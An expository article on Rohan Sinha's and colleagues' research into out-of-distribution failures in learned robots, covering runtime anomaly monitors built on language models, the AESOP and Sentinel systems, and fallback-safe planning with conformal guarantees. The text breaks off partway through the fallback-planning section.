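# Rohan Sinha's case for system-level robustness in learned robots

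## Sinha's position and the argument behind it

Rohan Sinha is a robotics researcher at Stanford University who works on the reliability of robots that run on machine-learned models. He argues that these robots will encounter situations unlike their training data, and that their models may fail there without any outward sign. He concludes that engineers should assess and ensure safety at the level of the whole robot. He has developed nearly all of this argument with co-authors, many from the same laboratory.

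Sinha came to Stanford as a master's student in 2020 and began a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics in 2022, according to Stanford University's *Rohan Sinha* page. His adviser is Marco Pavone, who heads the Autonomous Systems Lab. Sinha has also been a student researcher at Google DeepMind Robotics and won an outstanding paper award at the 2024 Robotics: Science and Systems conference (RSS), according to Stanford University's *Student Speakers* announcement for a seminar he gave in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Research Labs* page lists him as lead author of the winning paper, which is about anomaly detection with large language models. He still appears to be a doctoral student. The lab's own site, Stanford ASL, lists him as one, and *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) gave Stanford as his affiliation in November 2026. Public listings show no thesis yet, but it may be close,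 since Stanford University's page on *Mac Schwager*, a Stanford roboticist, names Sinha among the students whose oral examinations Schwager evaluates.

### Two imagined robots

Nine members of Pavone's lab gave the fullest statement of the position in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022). The paper uses two imagined robots to explain what the problem is and which parts of it roboticists should work on. It reports no experiments and proposes no algorithm.

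One robot is a drone that delivers packages in a city. Its *autonomy stack*, meaning all the parts that run the robot, has four stages. A perception system works out where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module estimates what other drones and people will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Several of these stages contain models fitted to data. The other robot is an arm that folds clothes, washes dishes and clears up rubbish in people's homes. A single *learned policy*, a trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does, takes in camera images and outputs movements without separate stages.

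Robots like the household arm have since moved closer to ordinary practice. Many now run on a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. A foundation model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions is a *vision-language-action model*. Masha Itkina of the Toyota Research Institute wrote in a talk abstract (RSS, 2025) that large models of this type are increasingly the norm in the robot learning literature.

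Both robots will work in places that differ from the ones where engineers collected the training data. The drone may fly at night with a vision system trained on daytime pictures. The arm learned in a laboratory but will work in homes, each with its own pots, pans and clothes. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. An input or situation unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

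### Two notions of OOD

Sinha and colleagues complained that researchers often leave the definition of the second term implicit, and they distinguished two ideas that it commonly refers to.

The first idea concerns populations of data. Suppose the training examples are pairs (x, y), such as an image and the correct label for it, drawn from a distribution P_train. Engineers fit a model f that predicts y from x, and the robot then meets data from a distribution P_test. A distribution shift has occurred if P_test differs from P_train. It can take several forms:

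- In a *covariate shift* the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. The day-trained drone flying at night is the standard case.
- In a *label shift* the mix of answers changes: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. A pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians undergoes one.
- In a *concept shift* the process that generates the data itself changes. As the drone's motors wear out, the same command produces a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes dangerously wrong.

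The second idea, which Sinha and colleagues call *functional uncertainty*, concerns a specific model f and a specific prediction. The engineer asks where f is competent and where it is not. Even without distribution shift, when P_test equals P_train, a finite sample will contain few or no examples of the rarest inputs, and f may do badly on them. Competence also depends on what the prediction is used for. An engineer can measure it generically, by the statistical distance between predicted and true probabilities, or by performance on the task, such as how well the drone lands.

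The concept of distributional shift is useful for describing average performance, such as how much a detector's expected error grows at night. When a drone has a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust the result from a single image, the relevant concept is functional uncertainty. Much of the machine-learning literature on OOD data deals with averages, but Sinha and colleagues think a robot needs both concepts.

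### The argument in five premises

Sinha and colleagues did not number the steps of their argument, but it comes apart into five premises:

1. Finite training data cannot cover the open world.
2. Learned models can fail on unfamiliar inputs while remaining confident.
3. The accuracy of one component does not settle whether the robot is safe.
4. In safety-critical use, engineers cannot wait for a failure and then retrain.
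5. A robot must always act, so an alarm is not enough without a safe next action.

**Coverage.** No designer can list in advance every combination of power lines, trees and other companies' drones in a city. Researchers in this field still hold this view despite newer and larger models. Christopher Agia, a frequent co-author of Sinha's, writes in the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) that robots in uncontrolled settings "will inevitably encounter" out-of-distribution (OOD) scenarios, even when their policies are built from foundation models.

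Simple arithmetic supports the word "inevitably". Let p be the share of flights that contain a situation the training data did not represent, and treat flights as independent. The chance that n flights include at least one such situation is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows, for any p above zero. If p is one in 100,000, a fleet has a 63% chance of meeting such a situation in 100,000 flights and a more than 99.99% chance in a million.

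The expected harm per flight is roughly p times the chance that the situation ends in failure, times the severity of that failure. The premise establishes only that p is above zero, and Sinha and colleagues did not estimate any of the three factors. Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, because models generalise to some extent. Someone could accept the premise and still believe that enough data will make both p and the chance of failure low enough for practical purposes.

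Unfamiliar inputs would be a much smaller problem if a model's confidence reliably fell when it encountered them. A classifier usually ends in a *softmax* step, which converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across the classes it has learned. An object from none of those classes still gets probabilities that add up to one, and nearly all of the total may go to a single class. Sinha and colleagues describe such outputs as often "confidently wrong" on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Calibration* methods make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, but the match is hard to preserve once conditions shift. Agia adds that for policies built on internet-trained models, it is often unclear where the reliable region ends, so failures can come abruptly.

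This is a premise about what can happen, and better-calibrated models would weaken it. They would not refute the wider argument, because uncertainty and danger are different quantities. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) states that a robot's uncertainty alone is unlikely to identify every safety-critical situation.

**Components and the whole robot.** The case for a system-level view rests mainly on the premise that the effect of a component's error depends on the rest of the robot and its situation. The drone illustrates this best. Its object detector might miss a distant bird of a breed absent from the training data, or it might miss a nearby tree. An accuracy score counts either error as one miss. Missing the bird will probably never matter, since the drone has time to take more pictures and may not be heading that way. But at high speed, missing the tree in one image can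 be enough to make a collision unavoidable. The difference depends on the distance, the speed, the planned path and the drone's other sensors, and a test of the detector alone includes none of these.

So a robot with a fairly inaccurate component can be safer than one with a very accurate component. Sinha and colleagues conclude that measures of uncertainty should be goal-oriented, meaning they should track how an error passes through the rest of the stack and affects the task. The example is a thought experiment, but it hardly needs data to support it. It doesn't show how much a better detector would help, though in most robots it would surely help a good deal.

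Waiting for a learned robot to fail and then retraining it on the recording has several problems. Some failures, such as a drone not seeing a pedestrian, are unacceptable even once. A robot that meets strict reliability requirements also rarely fails as a system, even when its learned parts make frequent errors, because its other parts compensate for them. A drone that uploads its data only after an incident therefore discards most of the evidence of its models' errors. Even the data it keeps may not help, since simply adding new examples to the training set can leave spurious correlations in place and do little to prevent the rarest failures.

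Unlike the others, this premise depends on the stakes. An arm that drops a milk carton while setting a table does little harm, so it is sensible to let that robot fail and then retrain it. The premise applies fully to cars and to drones flying over streets, but much less to kitchen robots.

**Acting after the alarm.** A drone in flight can't simply return no answer when its predictions are uncertain, as an image classifier can, because hovering, turning back and carrying on are all actions with risks. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot may be unreliable, is not enough. The robot also needs a *fallback*, a safer course of action to switch to, and someone has to check that the fallback is in fact safer. Landing, for example, is a poor choice if the drone's vision has just failed and there is a busy road below. Sinha and colleagues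 therefore want engineers to design monitors, decision-making and fallbacks together.

Others in the field agree that "detection alone is not enough", as Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in her keynote abstract in the *final program* of a 2025 workshop. Handing control to a human is one possible response, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* warns that overly cautious handovers can overwhelm operators and add delay. The premise applies even less strongly to the household arm, because it can usually leave an unfamiliar object where it is.

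Together, the premises support building safeguards around learned models, but they do not show that any particular safeguard works. Sinha and colleagues conceded that provable safety guarantees are "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component. They offered this as a reason to monitor robots at runtime, but it applies equally to the monitors and fallbacks, which operate in the same environment. Any guarantee about them holds only where its assumptions are met.

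### Three timescales, six questions

Sinha and colleagues based a research programme on this argument and sorted its problems by how much of the robot's life each one covers.

| Timescale | Research question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time decisions | 1. Can information from the whole stack reveal that a robot relying on a learned model will perform poorly, before it fails? | Flagging an unreliable object detector before the drone reaches the tree |
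| Real-time decisions | 2. Can engineers design decision-making that works with such monitors and withstands high uncertainty? | Landing safely with limited sensing |
| Whole episodes | 3. Can methods account for inputs that are correlated over time? | A full night's flight on vision trained by day |
| Whole episodes | 4. Can the robot's own decisions reduce the shift? | Avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where data are thin |
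| Data lifecycle | 5. How can data from operation make the models more robust? | Learning how wind affects a loaded drone, across many trips |
| Data lifecycle | 6. Which of those data should engineers keep and label? | A small drone with little storage |

The middle timescale is the least familiar. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but a robot's inputs are not. Engineers might train a car's vision model on shuffled images from many trips in all sorts of weather, while a single trip usually has one sort of weather throughout. So even in *nominal* conditions, the ordinary conditions in which the robot is known to work well, the inputs on a given trip differ from the training mix. Errors then come in runs. A detector that misses one image in a hundred at random has the same average accuracy as one that misses every image on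 one night in a hundred, but only the first is fit for use in flight. Sinha and colleagues asked how many missed detections in a row the drone can tolerate, and how it could find out in time.

The robot also causes some of the shift. If engineers use data from a slow, cautious drone to model how other aircraft react, the model may not hold for a drone that flies aggressively. When the drone relies on that model to fly aggressively, the other aircraft behave differently and the predictions go wrong. This influence is a risk, but also an opportunity, because the robot can sometimes avoid causing a shift.

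The household arm is the clearest example on the longest timescale. Suppose engineers train it on ten tasks to maximize its average score. Training may then improve how it loads the dishwasher at the expense of how it sweeps the floor. A customer who mostly wants the floor swept will have a bad robot, even though its average score in the laboratory is good. Sinha and colleagues prefer consistent performance across tasks, so that performance suffers less when people's requests change.

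### From the 2022 paper to the 2026 seminar

Sinha's talks follow the outline of this programme but use newer methods. The RSS abstract for his talk of 25 June 2025, "Guardrails against failures", focuses on runtime monitors. Sinha proposed using language models as monitors because of their common-sense reasoning, with a "thinking fast & slow" scheme that lets a robot use them in real time. A third part of the talk dealt with the training data behind a policy's successes and failures.

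By the seminar of 15 May 2026, "Towards Trustworthy Autonomy", Sinha gave that third part equal weight. He organised the abstract around three questions: how to detect that a system is unreliable, how to intervene when it degrades, and how to improve it from experience in use. Detecting, responding and improving already appear in the 2022 paper as the three challenges for robotics, in a single sentence before the timescales.

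The kind of failure Sinha considers has changed more. The drone of 2022 failed because it did not see something. In 2026 Sinha wrote about deficiencies in a robot's "semantic reasoning", where the robot may see every object correctly but misjudge what the scene means. The new scheme has no separate headings for two of the earlier questions, on correlated inputs and on avoiding shifts by choice. The methods also have several lead authors. ML Anthology's *Sinha, Rohan* page lists Milan Ganai as first author of a 2025 paper on preventing OOD failures in real time, and Agia as first author of one on choosing training data.

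A workshop series on OOD generalization in robotics, which started at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023, has framed its questions much as the 2022 paper does. RSS (2025) lists the second edition without naming organisers, so the workshop's statements are weak evidence of Sinha's own views. Its speakers also disagreed with one another, and the programme included a keynote by Huazhe Xu titled "Robot OOD Generalization Does Not Exist".

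The latest work in the improvement strand is the behaviour-graph paper of November 2026, led by Erik Bauer with Sinha as a co-author. It concerns the sixth question, which data to collect. Bauer and colleagues grouped recordings of a robot arm's attempts into a diagram of recurring behaviours, showing the share of attempts that went from each behaviour to the next and on to success or failure. To find out which new data would help, they retrained the arm's policy on 30 extra demonstrations for each of several data-collection strategies. On a table-setting task, the success rate improved only with demonstrations that had the milk carton at the far left, the one position missing from the original training data. On a longer cooking task, no strategy aimed at a single step made a significant difference. Of 18 people who used both the diagrams and plain video to choose a strategy, 16 preferred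 the diagrams, though their choices were about equally good with either.

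## Detecting situations a robot was not trained for

When the drone misses a tree, its object detector has made an error, and the rest of the robot determines how much the error matters. A robot can also fail when no component has made an error. Passengers have seen Tesla's autopilot disengage because of a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, and other Teslas have braked dangerously for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues introduced the term *semantic anomaly* for such cases, where familiar things appear in a combination that misleads the robot.

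Every detection in these cases is arguably correct. The objects on the truck are traffic lights, and a planner that obeys traffic lights does what its designers intended. Common driving datasets don't distinguish working lights from lights a driver should ignore, so a detector can score perfectly on its own test and still cause the car to stop on a motorway.

Each component passes the test that its designers set, and the car still stops in the wrong place. Someone could argue that a component is always to blame, since engineers could add a label for lights being transported or a new rule to the planner, but they can do that only after somebody has thought of the case. This example supports the premise that component accuracy doesn't determine whether a robot is safe more directly than the drone example does.

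Semantic anomalies differ from two other problems that monitors check for. A *perception error* is a wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian. *Visual novelty* means that an image looks unlike the training images, such as one of a new road in strange light, and it is often harmless. The billboard can mislead a car even when there is no perception error and the image is not visually novel.

### A language model as the monitor

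Amine Elhafsi led a team that tried using a large language model to recognise semantic anomalies, because people spot them easily and such models are trained on a great deal of human writing. Sinha prepared the simulated car's software and took part in the driving experiments.

Twice a second, an object detector turned the car's camera image into a list of phrases such as "a car on the road". Following a prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model now several generations old, then considered whether each item was common, whether it could influence the car and whether the car could drive safely near it. Finally, the model classed the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

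The test, run in the CARLA driving simulator, contained 50 anomalies: 16 stop signs on billboards or posters, 19 traffic lights on trucks, and 15 strange objects such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. Elhafsi and colleagues compared the language model with two standard detectors. *SCOD* estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is about its own output. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary driving images. They also tested whether each method could find plain perception errors.

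| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Perception errors caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The scoring was lenient for all three methods. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if a method raised even one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms image by image. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of images would detect about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten images, so the reported 92% detection rate is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is better evidence, because that detector had almost the same false-alarm rate under the same rule and detected only about half as many anomalies.

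Most of the language model's mistakes came from errors by the object detector. The detector was trained on real photographs and sometimes misidentified objects in the simulator's images, such as describing an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied perfect scene descriptions instead, the language model detected all 50 anomalies, and the false alarm rate fell to 8%.

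The language model had little chance of noticing perception errors because it received only the detector's list. SCOD did much better, but Elhafsi and colleagues had deliberately loosened its threshold until it also raised alarms on about half of the correct images, which is too many for running a car. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on this task, since it raised alarms more often on correct images than on faulty ones. The methods complement each other, but a system that combined them would also raise the false alarms of each.

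### Failures with no semantic cause

In a second experiment, a single learned policy, CLIPort, controlled a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues ran 250 trials with only blocks and bowls, 250 with an unrelated extra object, and 250 with an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects, which is fairly close to what a person would do. An autoencoder, a standard novelty detector that checks how well a network can reconstruct an image, flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the unrelated objects.

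In the trials with lookalikes, the language model raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 failures (83%) and 103 of the 114 successes (90%). In the trials with unrelated objects, it raised an alarm in 15% of failures and 16% of successes. So although the model agreed with people about what looks confusing, its alarms gave no useful information within either group about whether the arm would fail.

Part of the problem was the policy, which failed in about 30% of trials even with nothing extra on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for empty space. A description of the scene would not explain these failures. Elhafsi and colleagues concluded that a monitor needs *grounding*, meaning information about what this particular robot can and can't do. In two examples they examined, changing the order of the objects in the prompt also reversed the language model's verdict.

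### AESOP: a fast check and a slow one

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) grounded the monitor in the robot's own past experience. In their system, AESOP, a small model first checks whether anything unusual is happening, and a larger one then assesses whether it is dangerous.

The method runs as follows:

1. Engineers collect observations from nominal operation. An object detector describes each one in words, and a language model converts the description, together with the robot's task, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together.
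2. While the robot works, the system embeds each new observation in the same way.
3. It compares the new embedding e with the stored embeddings e₁, …, e_N. The simplest anomaly score is s(e) = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ)/(‖e‖‖eᵢ‖), the negative of the similarity to the closest match. A high score means that the robot has seen nothing much like this before. Most of the experiments used the five closest matches instead of one.
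4. To set the threshold, engineers score every stored observation against all the others, leaving out the observation itself because it would match perfectly. They take the 95th percentile of these scores, so about 5% of nominal observations lie above it.
5. If a new score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the scene description to a larger language model, which chooses between carrying on and one of several fallbacks. A planner keeps those fallbacks within reach while the robot waits for the answer.

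In a demonstration with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check because no keyboard had appeared in the stored data. The larger model classified the keyboard as irrelevant to landing, and the drone landed as planned.

The second stage is necessary because the robot makes so many checks. AESOP can run about ten a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 30 false alarms a minute on average. These would tend to come in bursts, since consecutive images are similar, but a drone that landed at every alarm would still rarely complete a delivery. Even if the larger model correctly dismissed nine out of ten, about three a minute would remain. A working robot would therefore need a stricter threshold or some way to combine alarms over time. Sinha and colleagues suggested that a robot could also learn from the larger model's classifications, so that a harmless anomaly would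 not trigger the slow stage twice.

Surprisingly, the fast stage outperformed GPT-4 in a text-only test about an air taxi. Sinha and colleagues built the memory from 80% of the nominal observations, which covered nearly all the nominal concepts. Using this memory, MPNet, a model with 110 million parameters, separated nominal from anomalous scenes with 93% accuracy. GPT-4 reached 75% when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step. The memory gave MPNet examples of what was normal for this robot, which GPT-4 had to infer. MPNet's accuracy fell when the memory covered fewer concepts, so the result depends on a thorough record of ordinary operation.

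The larger models were better at judging danger. On anomalies in the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning correctly decided whether the aircraft needed a fallback in 90% of cases. It missed 11% of the dangerous cases and raised needless alarms in 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was 52% accurate, which is close to guessing. A dangerous anomaly leads to a fallback only if both stages respond correctly. If the fast stage caught 95% and the slow stage 89%, and their errors were independent, the system would catch about 85% of dangerous anomalies.

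These text-only scenes contained at most three objects and no vision errors. In the CARLA driving scenes, embeddings from Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. To get this result, Sinha and colleagues had to correct the object detector's labels, which isn't possible on a moving car. Without the corrections, accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. MPNet caught only 69% of anomalies even with correct labels, and it did worse as scenes became more crowded.

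Embedding the camera image directly avoids the faulty labels, but it can cause the monitor to mistake ordinary roads for anomalies because they are new to it. With image embeddings from the CLIP model, the monitor caught 86% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate when its memory included ordinary images from the same routes. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the memory, the false alarm rate rose to 57%. With Mistral's text embeddings, it rose to 19%, so describing the scene in words reduced the effect of visual novelty without removing it.

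### Sentinel: watching what the policy does

AESOP monitors the scene around the robot. The robot arm that reached for empty space shows why it can be useful to monitor the robot's actions as well. Agia, Sinha and colleagues did so in 2024 with Sentinel, which Agia also presents in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Sentinel monitors *generative policies*, which draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. Two very different actions from such a policy can both be correct, for example when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Sentinel looks for two kinds of failure.

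The first is erratic action. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Sentinel samples many versions of each plan and measures the statistical distance D between the two distributions over the period they share. The distances are large if one plan goes left, the next goes right and the one after goes left again. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run, η = D₁ + D₂ + …, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

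Agia and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that uses past cases to bound an error rate. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from past successful runs, with a small correction for the number of runs, then at most about 5% of new successful runs will trigger an alarm, provided they come from the same distribution. This bounds only false alarms. Bounding missed failures would also require recordings of failures, which Sentinel was designed to work without.

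A policy can also fail without moving erratically, by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch this, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is still making progress, given the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs an immediate response. Sentinel raises the alarm if either check detects a failure.

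Together, the checks caught over 97% of failures across the simulated and real tasks. On runs where the robots mostly failed to make progress, the consistency check alone caught 44% and the two checks together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check caught 8 of 10 failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be about 70%.

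The same experiments showed that novelty does not always lead to failure. Two simulated robots had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three embedding-based detectors raised an alarm on every one of those successful runs. The best version of Sentinel's consistency check raised no alarm on 93% of them.

### Results with newer models

Researchers have since tested monitors on much larger policies. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on recordings of both successful and failed runs. One part rates the risk visible in the current camera image. Another predicts the outcome of the robot's next actions and rates the risk of that outcome. ReAP's *balanced accuracy* averaged 80% across four simulated settings and 80% across three tasks on a real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught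 and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

In the same tests, Sentinel's consistency check scored 51 to 58% in simulation and 55 to 72% on the real robot. Agia's good results with that check did not carry over to these policies. But Liu and colleagues tested only half of Sentinel, leaving out its video check. ReAP also had the benefit of recorded failures, which for the real robot came from the same tasks as the test.

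Researchers also use vision-language models to look for semantic anomalies on the road. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor that gives camera frames directly to a 7-billion-parameter model, without the list of phrases that caused so many problems for Elhafsi's monitor. But *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) calls prompting such models unreliable for safety-critical detection, and proposes training a compact model on human-checked labels.

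Looking at the scene alone may also be the wrong approach. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* that a car can behave well or badly in the same strange scene. Their monitor first predicts what the car should do, then compares that with what the car did. On 235 generated video clips, it caught 77% of anomalies, against 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 12% against 7%.

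### Monitors can fail too

An obvious objection is that all these monitors contain learned models, so they too can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. If a policy fails on 1% of runs and the monitor misses 20% of the failures, then 0.2% of runs fail without an alarm. The disputed assumption in this calculation is that the miss rate measured in tests also holds in the conditions that make the policy fail in use. The case for monitors then rests on the claims that they have broader training than the robot's own models, make different errors, and can draw on the robot's own experience.

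Broader training does help. Text-davinci-003 recognised traffic lights on a truck without any training on the driving task. But the object detector that supplied its input failed on simulated images because it was trained on real ones, and the same problem later cut AESOP's accuracy to 70%. Both are cases of distribution shift inside the monitor, as the objection predicts.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *SAFECAST*. They took SAFE, a monitor that reads a vision-language-action model's internal state and has an alarm threshold set by conformal calibration, and changed the lighting, objects, clutter and instructions. Training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered cases improved its results, but not always enough to beat a rule that predicts failure every time. With a policy called π0 on a real robot, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 and the improved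 version, SAFECAST, 0.54. (F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The rule would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. It would be useless in practice, since it would stop every run, but a monitor that scores below it is not a strong safeguard. With another policy, π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the rule, 0.81 to 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still degrade under changes their altered cases did not cover, and that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

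The claim about different errors has better support. SCOD found perception errors that the language model missed, and each of Sentinel's checks caught failures that the other missed. But the errors are not fully independent, because darkness or a dirty lens can cause a policy and its monitor to fail together if both depend on the same camera.

Grounding in the robot's experience has an advantage over the other two because its errors are usually needless alarms. An unfamiliar input tends to lie far from everything in AESOP's memory, so the detector flags it. On the unseen routes, CLIP's false alarms rose to 57%, but it missed only 1% of the anomalies. A needless alarm is generally the safer mistake, as long as the robot can then do something safe. But the detector may miss a dangerous scene that resembles an ordinary one. In the air-taxi test, a single bird counted as normal and a large swarming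 flock did not, but their descriptions are similar enough that a detector with few examples in memory could mistake the flock for the bird.

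## Fallback plans and what their guarantees cover

If a delivery drone's vision fails above a busy road, landing and flying on blind are both dangerous. A planner that only then starts looking for a safe option may find none. The drone therefore needs to make sure before it crosses that it can reach one side of the road or the other without vision.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) objected that researchers had often assumed a safe fallback, such as handing control to a human, would be available. They designed a planner that changes how the robot behaves in ordinary operation so that a safe fallback is still available when the alarm comes.

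### Recovery sets

The planner needs a safe place to aim for. While its vision works, the drone has an estimate of its full state x, meaning its position, speed and tilt. When the vision fails, it keeps only the measurements y = g(x) that don't depend on the learned model, such as speed and tilt from internal sensors. A *recovery set* is a set of safe states X_R with a control rule π_R that uses only y and keeps the robot inside the set:

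f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every disturbance w within known limits.

Here f gives the robot's next state, and w stands for disturbances such as wind. Once the robot is inside the set, it can stay safe indefinitely without its learned vision. For the drone, the set could be all states in which it has landed away from the road, and the rule is to leave the motors off. A recovery set can also consist of states in flight. In one simulation, the drone abandoned a landing and escaped by climbing steadily into open space.

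"Safe" in this definition means only that the robot satisfies the constraints its engineers wrote down. If those constraints require only that a drone land, it counts as safe even when it lands in a field full of children.

### Two plans with the same first action

*Model predictive control* (MPC) repeatedly plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time:

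1. The nominal plan heads for the goal.
2. The fallback plan reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the measurements that survive a vision failure.
3. The planner requires both plans to begin with the same action, and the robot takes it.
4. If no alarm comes, the robot plans again. If one does, the robot carries out the rest of the fallback plan it already has, then switches to the rule that keeps it in the recovery set.

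The two plans share their first action, so by the time an alarm can interrupt the robot, it has already taken the first step of its fallback. It also doesn't need to make a new plan from a vision estimate that has just become unreliable.

Vision-based estimates always have some error, so engineers first choose how large an error the planner must tolerate. A *perception fault* is an error beyond that limit. The planner works out every state the robot could reach under tolerable errors and disturbances, and accepts a fallback only if all of them are safe and lead into the recovery set. A higher limit triggers fewer fallbacks but makes the robot more cautious in ordinary flight.

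Sinha and colleagues simulated a simplified drone crossing a road, with a recovery set on either side. The drone kept its fallback on the near side, slowed down, and switched to the far side once it found a plan that got it across. With a comparison planner, which looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone came down on the road. The first planner gave up some speed to keep a fallback available, though the drone's vision might never have failed.

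Sinha and his colleagues proved that the robot will always satisfy its constraints if the planner has a valid solution at the start and no perception fault occurs before the alarm. They used a perfect alarm in the drone simulations, but a real alarm needs its own guarantee.

### How many faults engineers must record

Sinha and colleagues used conformal calibration to bound missed faults, whereas Sentinel uses it to bound false alarms. In each calibration run, engineers record the anomaly score when the vision error first exceeds the limit. In use, the alarm sounds unless the current score is lower than nearly all of the recorded scores. Using only the first fault from each run avoids the problem of correlation between consecutive images.

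With n recorded faults and a chosen tolerance δ, the bound is

P(no alarm by the time of the first fault, given that a fault occurs) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

TV is the *total variation distance*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the faults that occur in use differ from the recorded ones. If it is zero and engineers want a total bound of 5%, 1/(n + 1) must be below 0.05, so they need more than 19 recorded faults. With fewer, the method can meet the bound only by sounding the alarm all the time. For a bound of one in a million, they would need about a million recorded faults.

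That last figure overstates the difficulty in one way, because the bound applies only to flights on which a fault occurs. If vision fails on one flight in a thousand, a miss rate of one in a thousand reduces missed faults to one flight in a million, and about a thousand recorded faults would be enough. But recording that many would take about a million flights. Engineers could save time by provoking faults, for instance by flying in bad weather. The provoked faults would have to resemble the natural ones, or the TV term would grow.

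The TV term is the most serious limit on the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. They showed that it is zero if engineers collect the calibration data with the same planner and a monitor that knows the true errors, and the mix of environments then stays the same. So the guarantee covers shifts that engineers expected and sampled, such as rain for a camera trained in sunshine, but not the new kinds of fault that, under the coverage premise, will eventually occur. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise argue that engineers can't assume a safety guarantee holds outside the operating conditions they specified.

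For an expected shift, though, the method can work with few false alarms. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, with a vision model trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The weather could turn to rain or snow during a run, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every tolerance. At a total tolerance of 5%, the rate of false alarms was close to zero.

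In a test at 10% tolerance, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would have failed without it. The remaining stops were unnecessary, even where the vision error had passed its limit. The monitor checked the vision component rather than the whole aircraft, and an error of that size doesn't always steer an aircraft off the runway.

These are good results for so few runs, but the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so the TV term was zero by design. With at most 100 recorded faults, the method also couldn't have given a useful bound below about 1%. An aircraft that brakes to a stop may block other aircraft, and the constraint of staying within six metres of the centre line doesn't account for that risk. The system also couldn't return to normal operation after an alarm.

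### Waiting for a slow model

With AESOP's two-stage monitor, the robot keeps moving while the larger language model decides how to respond to an alarm. In one illustrated flight, the drone averaged about 2.5 metres a second. At that speed, it would travel 3.75 metres during a 1.5-second delay, which can be enough to put a landing site out of reach.

AESOP's planner therefore makes one nominal plan and a separate recovery plan for each available fallback. All of them share their first action, as in Fallback-Safe MPC. The recovery plans must also be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest delay the engineers allow for the larger model's answer. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared steps, usually slowing down and descending, until the answer is due, when the plans branch. If the larger model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone goes back to its original task.

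The accompanying theorem has four main assumptions:

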